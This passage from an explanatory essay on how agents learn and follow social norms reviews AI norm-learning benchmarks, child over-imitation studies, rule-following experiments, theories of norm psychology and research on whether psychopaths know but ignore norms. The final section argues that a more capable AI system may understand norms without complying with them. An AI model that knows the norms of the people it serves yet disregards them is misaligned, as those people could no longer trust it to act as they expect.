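| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 84.8 | 100 |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88 |
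| Allocation | Each shirt colour has its own seats | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67 |
| All 50 norms | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88 |

The models' main difficulty was learning the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of runs when the researchers told it the norm, more than twice as often as when it had to learn the norm itself. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, so the errands themselves were not the problem. What the models learned carried over fairly well to new places, where Opus 5's joint success was 51.3%. Four smaller models with publicly available parameters almost always failed. Developers have since released successors to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

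The human figure of 88% is based on the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues used the best results to check that people could solve the tasks, and they could, but the average person may have done better or worse than Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, using a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice. Without penalties, the simpler type of network always finished its errand in the café but rarely kept to the norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached only 10.7% of its goals, and its joint success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and an agent that stands still breaks few norms, so the networks seem to have learned caution more than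 the norm.

### Learning mainly from their own violations

The language models' guesses about the norm improved mostly in the first 50 steps and hardly improved after that, although the models kept breaking the norm and losing points for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

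At step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Other agents then made 173 such moves without being punished, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief until step 96, when a penalty led it to reconsider. A Bayesian learner would have given up the idea much sooner. Even if it assumed that only half of violations are punished, each unpunished move would halve the odds that the rule existed, and five would cut them by a factor of 32.

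The design of the test may have contributed to this. At each step, the model received a written record of the last ten steps and of up to five earlier ones in which it had broken the norm. The record did not include the other agents' penalties, which appeared only as red crosses in the picture of the current step. A model that did not update its guess at once could easily lose that evidence. A fairer comparison would record everyone's penalties in the same way. Still, the model carried a written guess from step to step and could have noted there what it had seen, but in the example it did not.

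The models also added rules that weren't part of the real norms. For a norm that made the queue bend left, Claude Opus 5 correctly described how to join the queue and move forward, but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort all the rules in the models' final guesses, it classed 43% of Opus 5's as additions with no basis in the real norm. These resemble the false norms that Oldenburg and Tan's learner accepted, although the models had sanctions to check them against. Sanctions may give a newcomer little reason to drop such rules, since it can avoid a corner of a café without breaking any norm.

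Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version practised choosing permitted moves and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves under unfamiliar norms rose from 53% to 84%. But when it had to learn a norm from scratch in the full test, joint success rose only from 0% to 13.7%. It still hardly changed its guesses after seeing how others behaved or what they were punished for. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

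### Copying habits along with the rule

*Reading the Room* (October 2026) tests whether models can separate a norm from the habits of the people who follow it. Hadfield co-authored both this paper and *NormGym*. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two other AI agents, which share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a tick symbol, starting a message with the made-up word "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model that gained a good deal from hearing the others' reasoning.

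Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed with this memory. But the newcomer was never told that there was a norm, and was told to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others would not engage. The models may therefore have failed because they did not suspect a hidden rule, rather than because they were unable to find one. A person who got "No response" every time might not think of tick symbols either.

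Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a second AI model that rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs, the simplest of which edited each message to match transcripts of the other agents' conversations. The other three wrote down a rule before applying it, and two of those compared the other agents' messages with the newcomer's unsuccessful ones.

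The modules helped a great deal, but how much depended on the model inside them. Messages followed the norm about 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, and about 35% with the two weaker models. Norms that required one small insertion were the easiest and were followed 61% of the time, while those that required using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17% of the time. When a model scored low on this last kind of norm, it may have understood the rule but miscounted.

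Wynn and colleagues next gave the other agents harmless habits. For example, the norm might be to use a smiley face, while one agent also wrote everything in lower case and another often used exclamation marks. No agent was refused an answer for leaving these habits out. The modules copied them anyway, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case, the only norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module's written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The designs that took into account which messages had been refused still copied habits, but somewhat less.

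Some of this copying was reasonable. The simplest module was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, which included these habits. Copying everything is also a safe policy when it has no downside. To find out which features mattered, a newcomer that has finally received an answer would have to leave them out one at a time, and each attempt would risk losing access again.

The researchers therefore made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. They told the newcomer and the modules about the limit. A learner that understood which behaviour was required would drop the sonnet and keep the norm. But both correct answers and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the modules. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues infer that the modules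 kept copying and ran out of words. They conclude that current models are good at mimicking behaviour but cannot tell which parts of it a group enforces.

### Why children copy needless steps

Children also copy more than they need to, which psychologists call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first observed it in 2005, when they showed 3- and 4-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the steps that plainly did nothing. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, later research found the same in adults and across cultures, but not in other primates. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip any step they recognise as irrelevant. Someone who learned Awá arrow-making that way would probably make good arrows but break the group's norms.

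Wynn and colleagues argue that children copy needless steps because they infer that the steps are norms. If so, over-imitation is a sign of normative competence, and the models' copying only looks similar. Psychologists disagree about this. Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children assume everything an adult does on purpose to an unfamiliar object helps to make it work. On this account, a child who taps the box before opening it mistakenly believes that tapping helps to open it. Lyons and colleagues found that children kept copying even when told to leave out anything silly, as one might expect if they thought the steps were necessary.

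The best evidence for the norm account is that children copy unnecessary steps and also protest when others leave them out. In a 2012 study by Ben Kenward, preschool children and a puppet watched a demonstration that included an unnecessary step, which the puppet then left out. Many of the children protested, some even after the puppet had reached the goal. By then they could see that the step wasn't needed, so a mistaken belief about how the object works does not explain their protests well. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues reported in 2013 that children protested more when an adult had presented the actions as the way to do a named activity than when she had presented them as a means to an end.

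Other findings count against a purely causal explanation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with familiar objects that were easy to understand. The children still copied unnecessary actions, and older children did so more. The older children also copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, although both showed how the object worked. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy irrelevant steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, and it would be odd if people became more confused about simple objects as they grew up.

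Still, confusion probably plays some part. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an earlier finding that children copied an irrelevant step less when the demonstrator used a different tool for it than for the step that worked. A separate tool may make it easier for children to see that the step does nothing.

*Social Learning in the Real-World* describes an experiment at a zoo that neither account explains well. Someone working with the researchers posed as a visitor, opened a transparent puzzle box once using some plainly useless steps, and walked away without teaching anyone. Most of the visitors who tried the box next, both children and adults, copied the useless steps without knowing they were in an experiment. A stranger's single performance is weak evidence of a norm, and the steps were easy to recognise as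 irrelevant. People may copy by default and only sometimes ask why afterwards.

If that is right, the models' copying is more like children's than Wynn and colleagues suggest. Children and models differ more clearly in when they stop copying. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Keupp and others in which children copied fewer irrelevant actions when doing so had a downside, whereas the models apparently kept copying until they ran out of words. The comparison is loose, because the children were handling real objects and the models were editing text under instructions to fit in.

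### Why NormGym found less copying

Li and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested the effect of irrelevant behaviour. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. Nobody was punished for not sharing the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

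The two results are compatible because they came from different models and tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the models that Wynn and colleagues used in their modules. It was also looking for a norm from the start, and a red cross marked the exact move that broke it. In the debates, a refusal applied to a whole message, and anything in the message could have caused it. That makes the cause much harder to identify, for a person as well as a model.

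The NormGym test was also easier to pass in two other ways. Li and colleagues chose norms that the model had already mastered, so the test could show whether a habit disrupted successful learning, but not how the model copes with habits when a norm is hard to find. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still score a joint success, because pausing broke no rule, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit.

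Even GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the two norms that banned a particular door. When the bottom door was banned, it took the other agents' pauses as a sign that the norm was about queueing and giving way, and missed the ban. Neither experiment tested a frontier model on habits that are burdensome to copy. Such a test would show whether stronger models have learned to tell what a group enforces or have only had clearer evidence to work with.

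## What moves people to follow norms

A newcomer who has worked out what a group enforces still needs a reason to comply. People have at least four, as pedestrians at a red light with no cars coming illustrate. Anna waits only when a police officer is nearby, because she fears a sanction. Ben crosses when he is alone but waits beside a stranger who impresses him. She would say nothing if he crossed, and he will never see her again, but he wants her to think well of him. Maria waits as long as the other pedestrians wait, and crosses when they cross. David waits even when he is alone at three in the morning. He has internalised the norm, meaning that he follows it for its own sake.

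Anna and Ben comply instrumentally, to avoid a fine or win a stranger's good opinion. Maria's motive is harder to classify. She may think it unfair to be the only one who waits, or she may take the crowd's behaviour as a sign of whether the rule still holds. Either way, she has the conditional preference that Bicchieri describes.

The usual test of whether someone has internalised a norm is whether they follow it when unobserved. With nobody around, Anna and Ben cross and David waits. But the test cannot show whether David waits out of habit, because he suspects a hidden camera, or because he imagines his mother's disapproval. Crossing doesn't prove indifference to the norm either, since someone who cares about it may still cross when late for a train.

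### Following a rule that costs money

In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) tested whether people would wait at red lights when nobody punished them for walking on. They told participants that the rule was to wait for green. Each participant walked a stick figure past five red lights on a computer screen, starting with €8 and losing €0.08 every second. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on sooner. Those who ignored the rule could keep up to €2 more than those who obeyed it.

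Of the 552 people who received this instruction, 62.5% waited at every light. Another 48 people learned when the lights would change but not that there was a rule, and only 12.5% of them waited at every light. So the habit of stopping at red lights explains only a little of the compliance, and stating the rule explains much more.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe such behaviour with a formula that separates what a norm requires from how much a person cares about it. Suppose someone divides €2 between herself and a stranger, and the norm is to split it equally. If she keeps *x* euros, her utility is

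*U* = *x* − φ*g*(|*x* − 1|)

Here *g* is the penalty for departing from the equal split, which rises faster the further she departs, and φ is her sensitivity to the norm. If *g* is the square of the departure, her best choice is to keep 1 + 1/(2φ) euros, up to the full €2. With a sensitivity of 5 she keeps €1.10, and with a sensitivity of 1 she keeps €1.50. At 0.5 or below she keeps everything, even though she knows the norm just as well.

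The researchers used waiting time as a rough measure of this sensitivity and, without telling the participants, put people with similar waiting times into groups of four. The groups then played ten rounds of a game in which each player could put tokens into a common pot. Each token put in returned half a token to each of the four members, so the group gained but the giver lost. Groups of rule-followers and groups of rule-breakers both began by contributing 58% of their tokens. By the last round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%.

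In randomly mixed groups, contributions fell to a little over 40%, and people who had waited longer at the lights gave no more than anyone else. This suggests that waiting did not simply measure generosity, which should have led them to give more in any group. They seem to have cooperated only while others did, as Bicchieri's account would predict, though the direct evidence that they responded more to other players' contributions was weak.

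In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) used a simpler version with one light to separate the motives. Most of their 14,034 participants were Americans taking part online. Each started with $1 and lost five cents a second, so following the rule by waiting cost about half the money. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule hurt nobody, but 70% still waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about the cost of waiting, 58% waited, which suggests that some of the others had followed the rule without thinking about the cost.

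To find people like Maria, the researchers had 159 participants decide whether they would follow a rule at each of five levels of compliance by others. About 20% followed it at every level, 34% at none and 31% only once enough others did. The rest showed no clear pattern. Participants were also less likely to follow the rule after seeing others break it. In a second round of the task, of those who saw nobody else, 77% waited, compared with 55% of those who saw six people break the rule.

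Gächter and colleagues then added other motives one at a time. In the first version, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. In two further versions, it also carried a risk of losing all one's earnings from the task, 10% in one and 90% in the other. The last column of the table uses data from separate participants to estimate how many would follow the rule regardless of what others did or thought.

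| Reasons to wait | Followed the rule | Would follow it regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 55% | 27% |
| Rule and donation | 61% | 39% |
| Rule, donation and 10% risk of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| Rule, donation and 90% risk of punishment | 78% | 57% |

A small risk of punishment added almost nothing, while near-certain punishment added 16 points. The last column measures internalised norms only in the first row, where there is no punishment to fear and nobody to protect. In the rows with punishment, someone who expects to lose money for not waiting will wait whatever other people do.

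Even there, participants may have had another motive. When the researchers asked onlookers what most people would think of breaking the rule, 90% said most people would find it inappropriate. A participant alone at her computer could imagine that disapproval too. She also knew that an experimenter had stated the rule and would see the data. Both research teams accept that participants may have been responding to what the experimenter wanted, but argue that following a rule means responding to a demand. Obeying an experimenter, though, isn't quite the same as following a norm that a group has developed. The experiments show that many people will pay to follow a pointless rule without the threat of punishment, but not how many do so for the rule's own sake.

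### Sripada and Stich's norm system

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006, reprinted 2012), the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit a motive to follow norms as ends in themselves. Fear of punishment and other instrumental reasons can add to this motive. Their model has two innate mechanisms, both specialised for norms.

The acquisition mechanism starts working automatically in early childhood. It detects behaviour that points to a norm, such as a scolding, infers the rule and passes it to the execution mechanism, which stores it in a "norm database". For each stored rule, the execution mechanism produces a motive to comply and a motive to punish others who break it, driven by emotions such as anger and disgust.

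In this model, people are motivated to follow any rule that enters the database. Yet an anthropologist can describe a village's dress code accurately without feeling any need to obey it. Sripada and Stich put explicit beliefs and reasoning in a partly separate system, so she could presumably store the dress code there, as a fact about the villagers. Whether a person is moved to follow a norm or only knows it would then depend on where in the mind the rule is stored.

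Part of their evidence is that every known society, including those that have had little contact with others, has norms and punishes people who break them. The same themes recur, but the details differ. Nearly all societies restrict violence, for example, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, whereas the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado. This pattern would make sense if people inherited a capacity for norms and learned their content.

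They also point to children, who at three to five can already distinguish rules about what people should do from what people usually do, and who start punishing rule-breakers without being taught to. Finally, people follow norms even when they have nothing to gain. They tip in restaurants they will never return to, and in anonymous games played only once, they share money with strangers and pay to punish players who don't.

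Many theorists have since adopted the idea. According to *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, their accounts usually combine an inherited motive to follow and enforce norms with rules of thumb for learning them, such as paying more attention to people of high status.

### Heyes's alternative

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, denies that people inherit any mechanism specialised for norms. She accepts most of Sripada and Stich's observations but thinks general learning and culture could explain them. All societies face similar problems of cooperation, so they may have arrived at norms independently. Early development is evidence of an innate mechanism only if children show an ability before they have had enough information to learn it. Children get a lot of information about norms, because adults praise them, scold them and comment on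 other people's behaviour, even while reading them a picture book.

She also doubts that laboratory games show how people behave elsewhere, because the experimenter is always watching. Studies in more natural settings find that when nobody is watching, people seldom give something up to punish someone who has wronged a third party. In small-scale societies, people rarely make such a sacrifice unless the offender has seriously harmed them or their relatives.

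Her positive evidence comes partly from brain studies. In several, people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food or money does, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In another study, people learned which of two options a group preferred and which of two boxes gave more points, and both kinds of learning relied on the same dopamine-dependent process. These results make a wholly separate system for norms less likely, though a specialised mechanism could still use the general reward system.

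Heyes also argues that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said this was not allowed. An innate mechanism for learning what a group requires should not make this mistake so easily. Those who think we have such a mechanism could answer that frequency is a useful clue to a norm, as it was for Oldenburg and Tan's simulated learner. Heyes would want independent evidence that making this mistake helped our ancestors.

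If she is right, general learning must be able to produce an internalised norm. She illustrates how with a Victorian child who has to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for the smiles and attention that follow. The sensation of standing up in that setting comes before those rewards so often that it becomes rewarding itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. The child now enjoys standing up for its own sake. Alternatively, standing up may become a reflex that would be hard to suppress even if adults told the child to stop.

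Heyes thinks that as children grow older, conversation teaches them to reason about what people ought to do and to feel guilt and indignation. She calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a mental tool that culture builds in each generation, much as it does the ability to read. Her account gives teaching a much larger role than Byrnes gave it in his exchange with van Merwijk.

Neither side has decisive evidence. Sripada and Stich's observations fit both accounts, and many of Heyes's arguments show only that their conclusion doesn't follow from their evidence. She presents her model as a hypothesis to test. Comparisons within a society could help, for instance by showing whether children who hear more talk about right and wrong start enforcing norms earlier. She says supporters of the inherited system have made little use of such evidence.

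The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because Heyes accepts that genetic evolution has made people unusually sensitive to social rewards. She rejects only the idea of an inherited system specifically for norms. A general desire for approval might be enough to start children following norms.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* explains why a taste for approval would have been useful. A child can learn from a scolding to avoid poisonous mushrooms, without having to eat one. A young farmer whose technique is poor gets an immediate frown from an experienced neighbour, whereas a failed crop comes months later and could have many causes. A good reputation also mattered greatly to people who moved camp often and owned little. Learning from approval only works if those who approve and disapprove have interests roughly in line with the learner's,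 as parents usually do. The paper suggests that approval could become rewarding through general learning, in which case even the taste for it need not be wholly innate.

### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Byrnes has since developed his suspicion about genes into a detailed proposal. He thinks the brain has something like a reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. One part of it, which he calls Approval Reward, is a supposed innate drive that makes other people's approval feel good. Unlike Sripada and Stich's innate motive, this drive is not specific to norms. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he uses it to explain why people take pride in following norms.

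The process starts when two people pay attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased, the person she is talking to feels good, and if she seems displeased, he feels bad. He therefore comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The effect is strongest with people he likes and considers important, whom Byrnes calls "friends and idols".

The reward then spreads to imagined reactions. When the person pictures Zoe hearing about something he has done, he feels a faint version of the reward her real approval would give him. This takes no effort and needs no audience, so Byrnes thinks most people do it thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he believes he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

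People can feel proud of following a norm even when no one is watching. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when he puts on a pair at home, because he half-imagines his friends seeing him. Over time, this pride also affects which wishes he regards as his own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If his friends admired the well-read instead, he would think the reverse.

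On this account, David waits at the light because breaking the norm feels bad even when he knows that nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately stop the fear. He allows that the effect may be small, and that people who are confident of getting away with something have other reasons to do it. But he distinguishes this kind of norm-following from transactional compliance, in which someone keeps looking for ways to gain by breaking a norm.

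If Byrnes is right, David and Ben are more alike than they seemed. Both respond to approval, though David only imagines the approval. David has still internalised the norm in the sense that he complies when nobody is watching and expects nothing in return. Whether he follows it for its own sake or for a pleasant feeling is partly a question of definition, and watching him at the light would not settle it.

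Heyes's conditioned reinforcement could also explain his behaviour, without any imagined audience. The two explanations could predict different results when a person changes company. If pride depends on picturing friends, it should fade fairly soon after someone stops admiring them. If the act itself has become rewarding through repetition, someone might go on enjoying it for years. Both seem to happen, since teenagers drop a fashion within weeks of changing friends, and adults keep the table manners of a home they were glad to leave.

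Much of the proposal is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a circuit of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks also produces compassion and spite. He supposes that part of this circuit marks another person as friend or enemy and so determines whether that person's pleasure feels good or bad. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that do this, and he calls such details speculative. The brain studies that Heyes cites fit Byrnes's idea that agreement is rewarding, but they fit equally well with the idea that people learn to value agreement.

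The claims about behaviour, that people enjoy approval and feel pride when alone, could be true even if he is wrong about the circuit. Those claims rest mostly on everyday experience, as does his estimate that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, with exceptions such as sociopaths, who seem to lack the drive. In the study by Gächter and colleagues, about a third of participants would not follow the rule however many others did. So even if nearly everyone has the drive, many people may still not follow a particular rule. The study does not refute his estimate, because few people long to impress an anonymous experimenter.

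### Whose approval counts

When Byrnes was young, he disobeyed his parents by downloading music from Napster. He thinks this is consistent with a drive for approval because people do not seek everyone's approval equally. Thirteen-year-olds tend to look up to seventeen-year-olds and regard forty-year-olds as irrelevant, so they copy the older teenagers' norms and may even make a show of breaking the adults'. He did hide the downloads from his parents, however, either because their disapproval still mattered to him or because he feared punishment. It is unclear from the story which was the reason.

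Oversized clothes are a good example because the norm is arbitrary. A teenager who is proud of his baggy jeans would be just as proud of skinny ones if his friends preferred them. The drive motivates people to follow norms but doesn't determine which ones, so it can make people honest or ruthless depending on the company they keep. Byrnes thinks even rebels mostly follow the norms of some other group, or of film characters they admire.

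The imagined audience may not be a real group. One anonymous reader of Byrnes's essay reported replacing the person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character they had chosen. The reader also reported feeling proud of selfish acts afterwards, a feeling they had almost never had before. This is only one report, but it illustrates how a drive for approval could stay intact while the norms it supports change completely.

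That flexibility also makes the account hard to test. Whatever norm a person follows, somebody can probably think of a friend or idol who would approve of it. In a stricter test, researchers would first establish whom people admire, then predict which norms they will adopt when those people disagree with the rest of the group.

### Why people punish others

Another reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms better than why they enforce them. Byrnes had argued that someone whose friends admire honesty will criticise liars so that her friends associate her with honesty. But this works only if the friends already understand that people punish what they oppose. In a group where nobody had ever punished a liar, criticising one would bring no approval, so some other motive must have started the practice. The reader suggested that sympathy for victims could be that motive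 where a breach causes harm, but people also punish harmless breaches, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps. In the first, people get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Suppose Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice starts to see her as an enemy and treats her with hostility. Everyone has seen many such scenes, so people learn that anger at someone usually means objecting to what that person is doing.

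In the second step, they use this pattern to send a message. Carol admires Doris, and Doris likes baggy jeans. When Ella wears skinny ones, Carol can show her loyalty to Doris by getting angry at Ella, and the thought of Doris noticing makes the anger feel good. Carol may not need to feel much real anger. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how a clash of interests turns a friend into an enemy.

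Heyes suggests another possible origin, which doesn't require a clash of interests. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events often make them tense. Someone who sees an unusual act may therefore feel uncomfortable and become less friendly to the person doing it, without intending to punish anyone. This would explain why people react to the wrong clothes as well as to a lie. Approval could then lead people to react this way deliberately and more often.

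The two accounts could be combined, but experiments have not yet shown whether people punish to win approval or because they want retribution. In one experiment that Heyes cites, people spent money to punish an offender even when they believed the offender would never find out, so they cannot have meant to teach the offender a lesson. They may have wanted retribution for its own sake, as Sripada and Stich's model would predict, or to look good to the experimenter, who could see every choice.

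## Knowing a norm without caring about it

In his 2022 exchange with van Merwijk, Byrnes mentioned high-functioning psychopaths as people who understand the norms they grew up with but do not want to follow them. Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Byrnes made the comparison in passing, but it supports a longer argument about AI:

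1. Some people understand their culture's norms as well as others do.
2. Those people are not moved to follow them.
3. So knowing a norm does not supply the motivation to follow it.
4. A more capable AI system knows more about norms.
5. So greater capability alone will not make an AI system comply.

One person who fully understood a norm and was completely unmoved by it would show that people can know a norm without being motivated to follow it, so the argument doesn't need every psychopath to fit that description. Some ordinary people come close, such as the participants in the traffic-light experiments who read the rule and broke it, but they may have cared about the rule a little and about the money more. The psychopath is supposed to understand the norm fully and not care about it at all.

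### Telling moral rules from conventions

Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis of psychopathy, would have rejected the first premise. He compared psychopaths to colour-blind people, who can use the words "red" and "green" without seeing the difference.

In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair seemed to confirm this with a task about two kinds of rule. If a teacher tells her pupils they may speak without raising their hands, most people, including children as young as three, think it is all right to do so. If she tells them they may hit each other, most people still think hitting is wrong. They treat the rule about raising hands as a convention, which someone in authority can suspend, and the rule against hitting as a moral rule.

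*The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris's critical review of this research, reports that Blair tested ten psychopaths and that six of them failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions as other people do. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they treated conventions as moral rules. Such a person might say that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is as forbidden as hitting the waiter. Several philosophers took the result to show that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements at all.

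Six people are a weak basis for that conclusion. All ten psychopaths were white men held in a treatment facility, and Sackris suggests they may have wanted to look especially strict about right and wrong. Even if the result is sound, it barely weakens the first premise, because a man who says nobody may wear pyjamas to a restaurant knows the norm and is mistaken only about what kind of rule it is.

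Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave a modified version of the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were moral wrongs, so nobody could make a good impression by calling every act a moral wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

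The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that the new format made the task easier. If five acts out of ten are moral wrongs, someone who recognises the five conventional ones gets the other five right without understanding them. Levy also points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and that those with the most pronounced emotional traits of psychopathy, such as shallow feelings, did worse. He thinks that clever people can work out the right answers from how others use moral words, and that a lack of feeling shows only when this method fails. If so, some psychopaths have learned which wrongs other people consider moral without seeing why, and that may be enough for knowing a culture's norms.

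Sackris goes further than Aharoni and colleagues, saying that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. But at least two of the five studies he lists as examples did not repeat Blair's task. One measured how strongly psychopaths' skin reacted to pictures, and the other used moral dilemmas. Studies have also found that young people with psychopathic traits distinguish less sharply between the two kinds of rule, although these young people tended to call most acts permissible, while Blair's adults called most acts forbidden. Blair's finding is therefore doubtful, but nobody has clearly refuted it.

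### The evidence from moral dilemmas

The phrase "know but don't care" comes from the study that used dilemmas, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). It compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 men with no criminal record. Clinicians had scored the offenders on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, using interviews and official records. The researchers counted anyone who scored at least 26 out of 40 as a psychopath, although most studies require 30.

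The men answered yes or no to 21 dilemmas. In some, they could save several people by an impersonal act, such as flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In others, they had to do the harm with their own hands, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal acts, and their answers did not differ significantly. The groups also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire that asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

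The questionnaire is better evidence than the dilemmas for the first premise. Cima and colleagues included it because psychopaths might lie, but lying matters less here than it seems to, because a man who falsely claims to think promises are important still knows what people expect him to say. The dilemmas are cases where society has no settled answer, which is one reason the researchers chose them, so someone could give unusual answers to all of them and still know every norm his neighbours follow.

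The study was also small. With 14 men in one group and 35 in another, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was close to one standard deviation, which psychologists would call large. In four of the dilemmas where a harmful act would save other people, the psychopaths approved of the act 20 to 40% more often than the other groups. That could be chance, or a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

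Another problem is that each dilemma ended with the question "Would you do it?", which asks what a person would do rather than what is right. If psychopaths knew right from wrong but didn't care, they would probably have answered this question differently from other people, but they did not. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This result fits the slogan better than the results of the study that coined it, though the participants were students answering a questionnaire, and none had to act.

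To see whether such studies agree, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 27 samples, with 4,376 people in total, in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016). People in some samples answered dilemmas like those above. Others took tests based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work, which ask people to weigh reasons. One test asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and which considerations matter most in deciding. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits gave less typical or less advanced answers.

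| Samples | Number | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | .14 |
| Choices in dilemmas | 17 | .16 |
| Reasoning about dilemmas | 11 | .10 |
| Published studies | 20 | .18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | .03 |

A correlation of .14 is small. If half of all people gave atypical answers, about 57% of the more psychopathic half would do so, compared with 43% of the other half. The true correlation may be smaller still, since the unpublished studies found almost no correlation. The result for reasoning could easily be chance, because the paper's analysis gives a p-value of .11, although the abstract calls the result significant. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −.41 to .67. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a later study of offenders, suggests one reason for weak overall results. Different psychopathic traits pushed people's decisions in opposite directions, and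 the total score was unrelated to their decisions.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopaths may understand morality better than most people assume. Later reviews agree. Sackris cites a 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, which covered 25 years of research and found diagnosed psychopaths as capable of moral judgement as other people. But nearly all of this research concerns moral judgement, often about situations nobody will ever face. It hardly covers whether psychopaths know everyday social norms, such as how loudly to talk on a bus.

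One study came closer by asking some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The participants were American online workers who varied in psychopathic traits. If these traits affected only personal standards, they should not have affected what people thought society accepts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, which reviews the study, reports that both personal standards and the understanding of society's standards seemed to play a part. Bicchieri's definition of a norm also depends on what people think others expect, so this is the most relevant evidence against the first premise, although the study concerned dilemmas rather than everyday norms.

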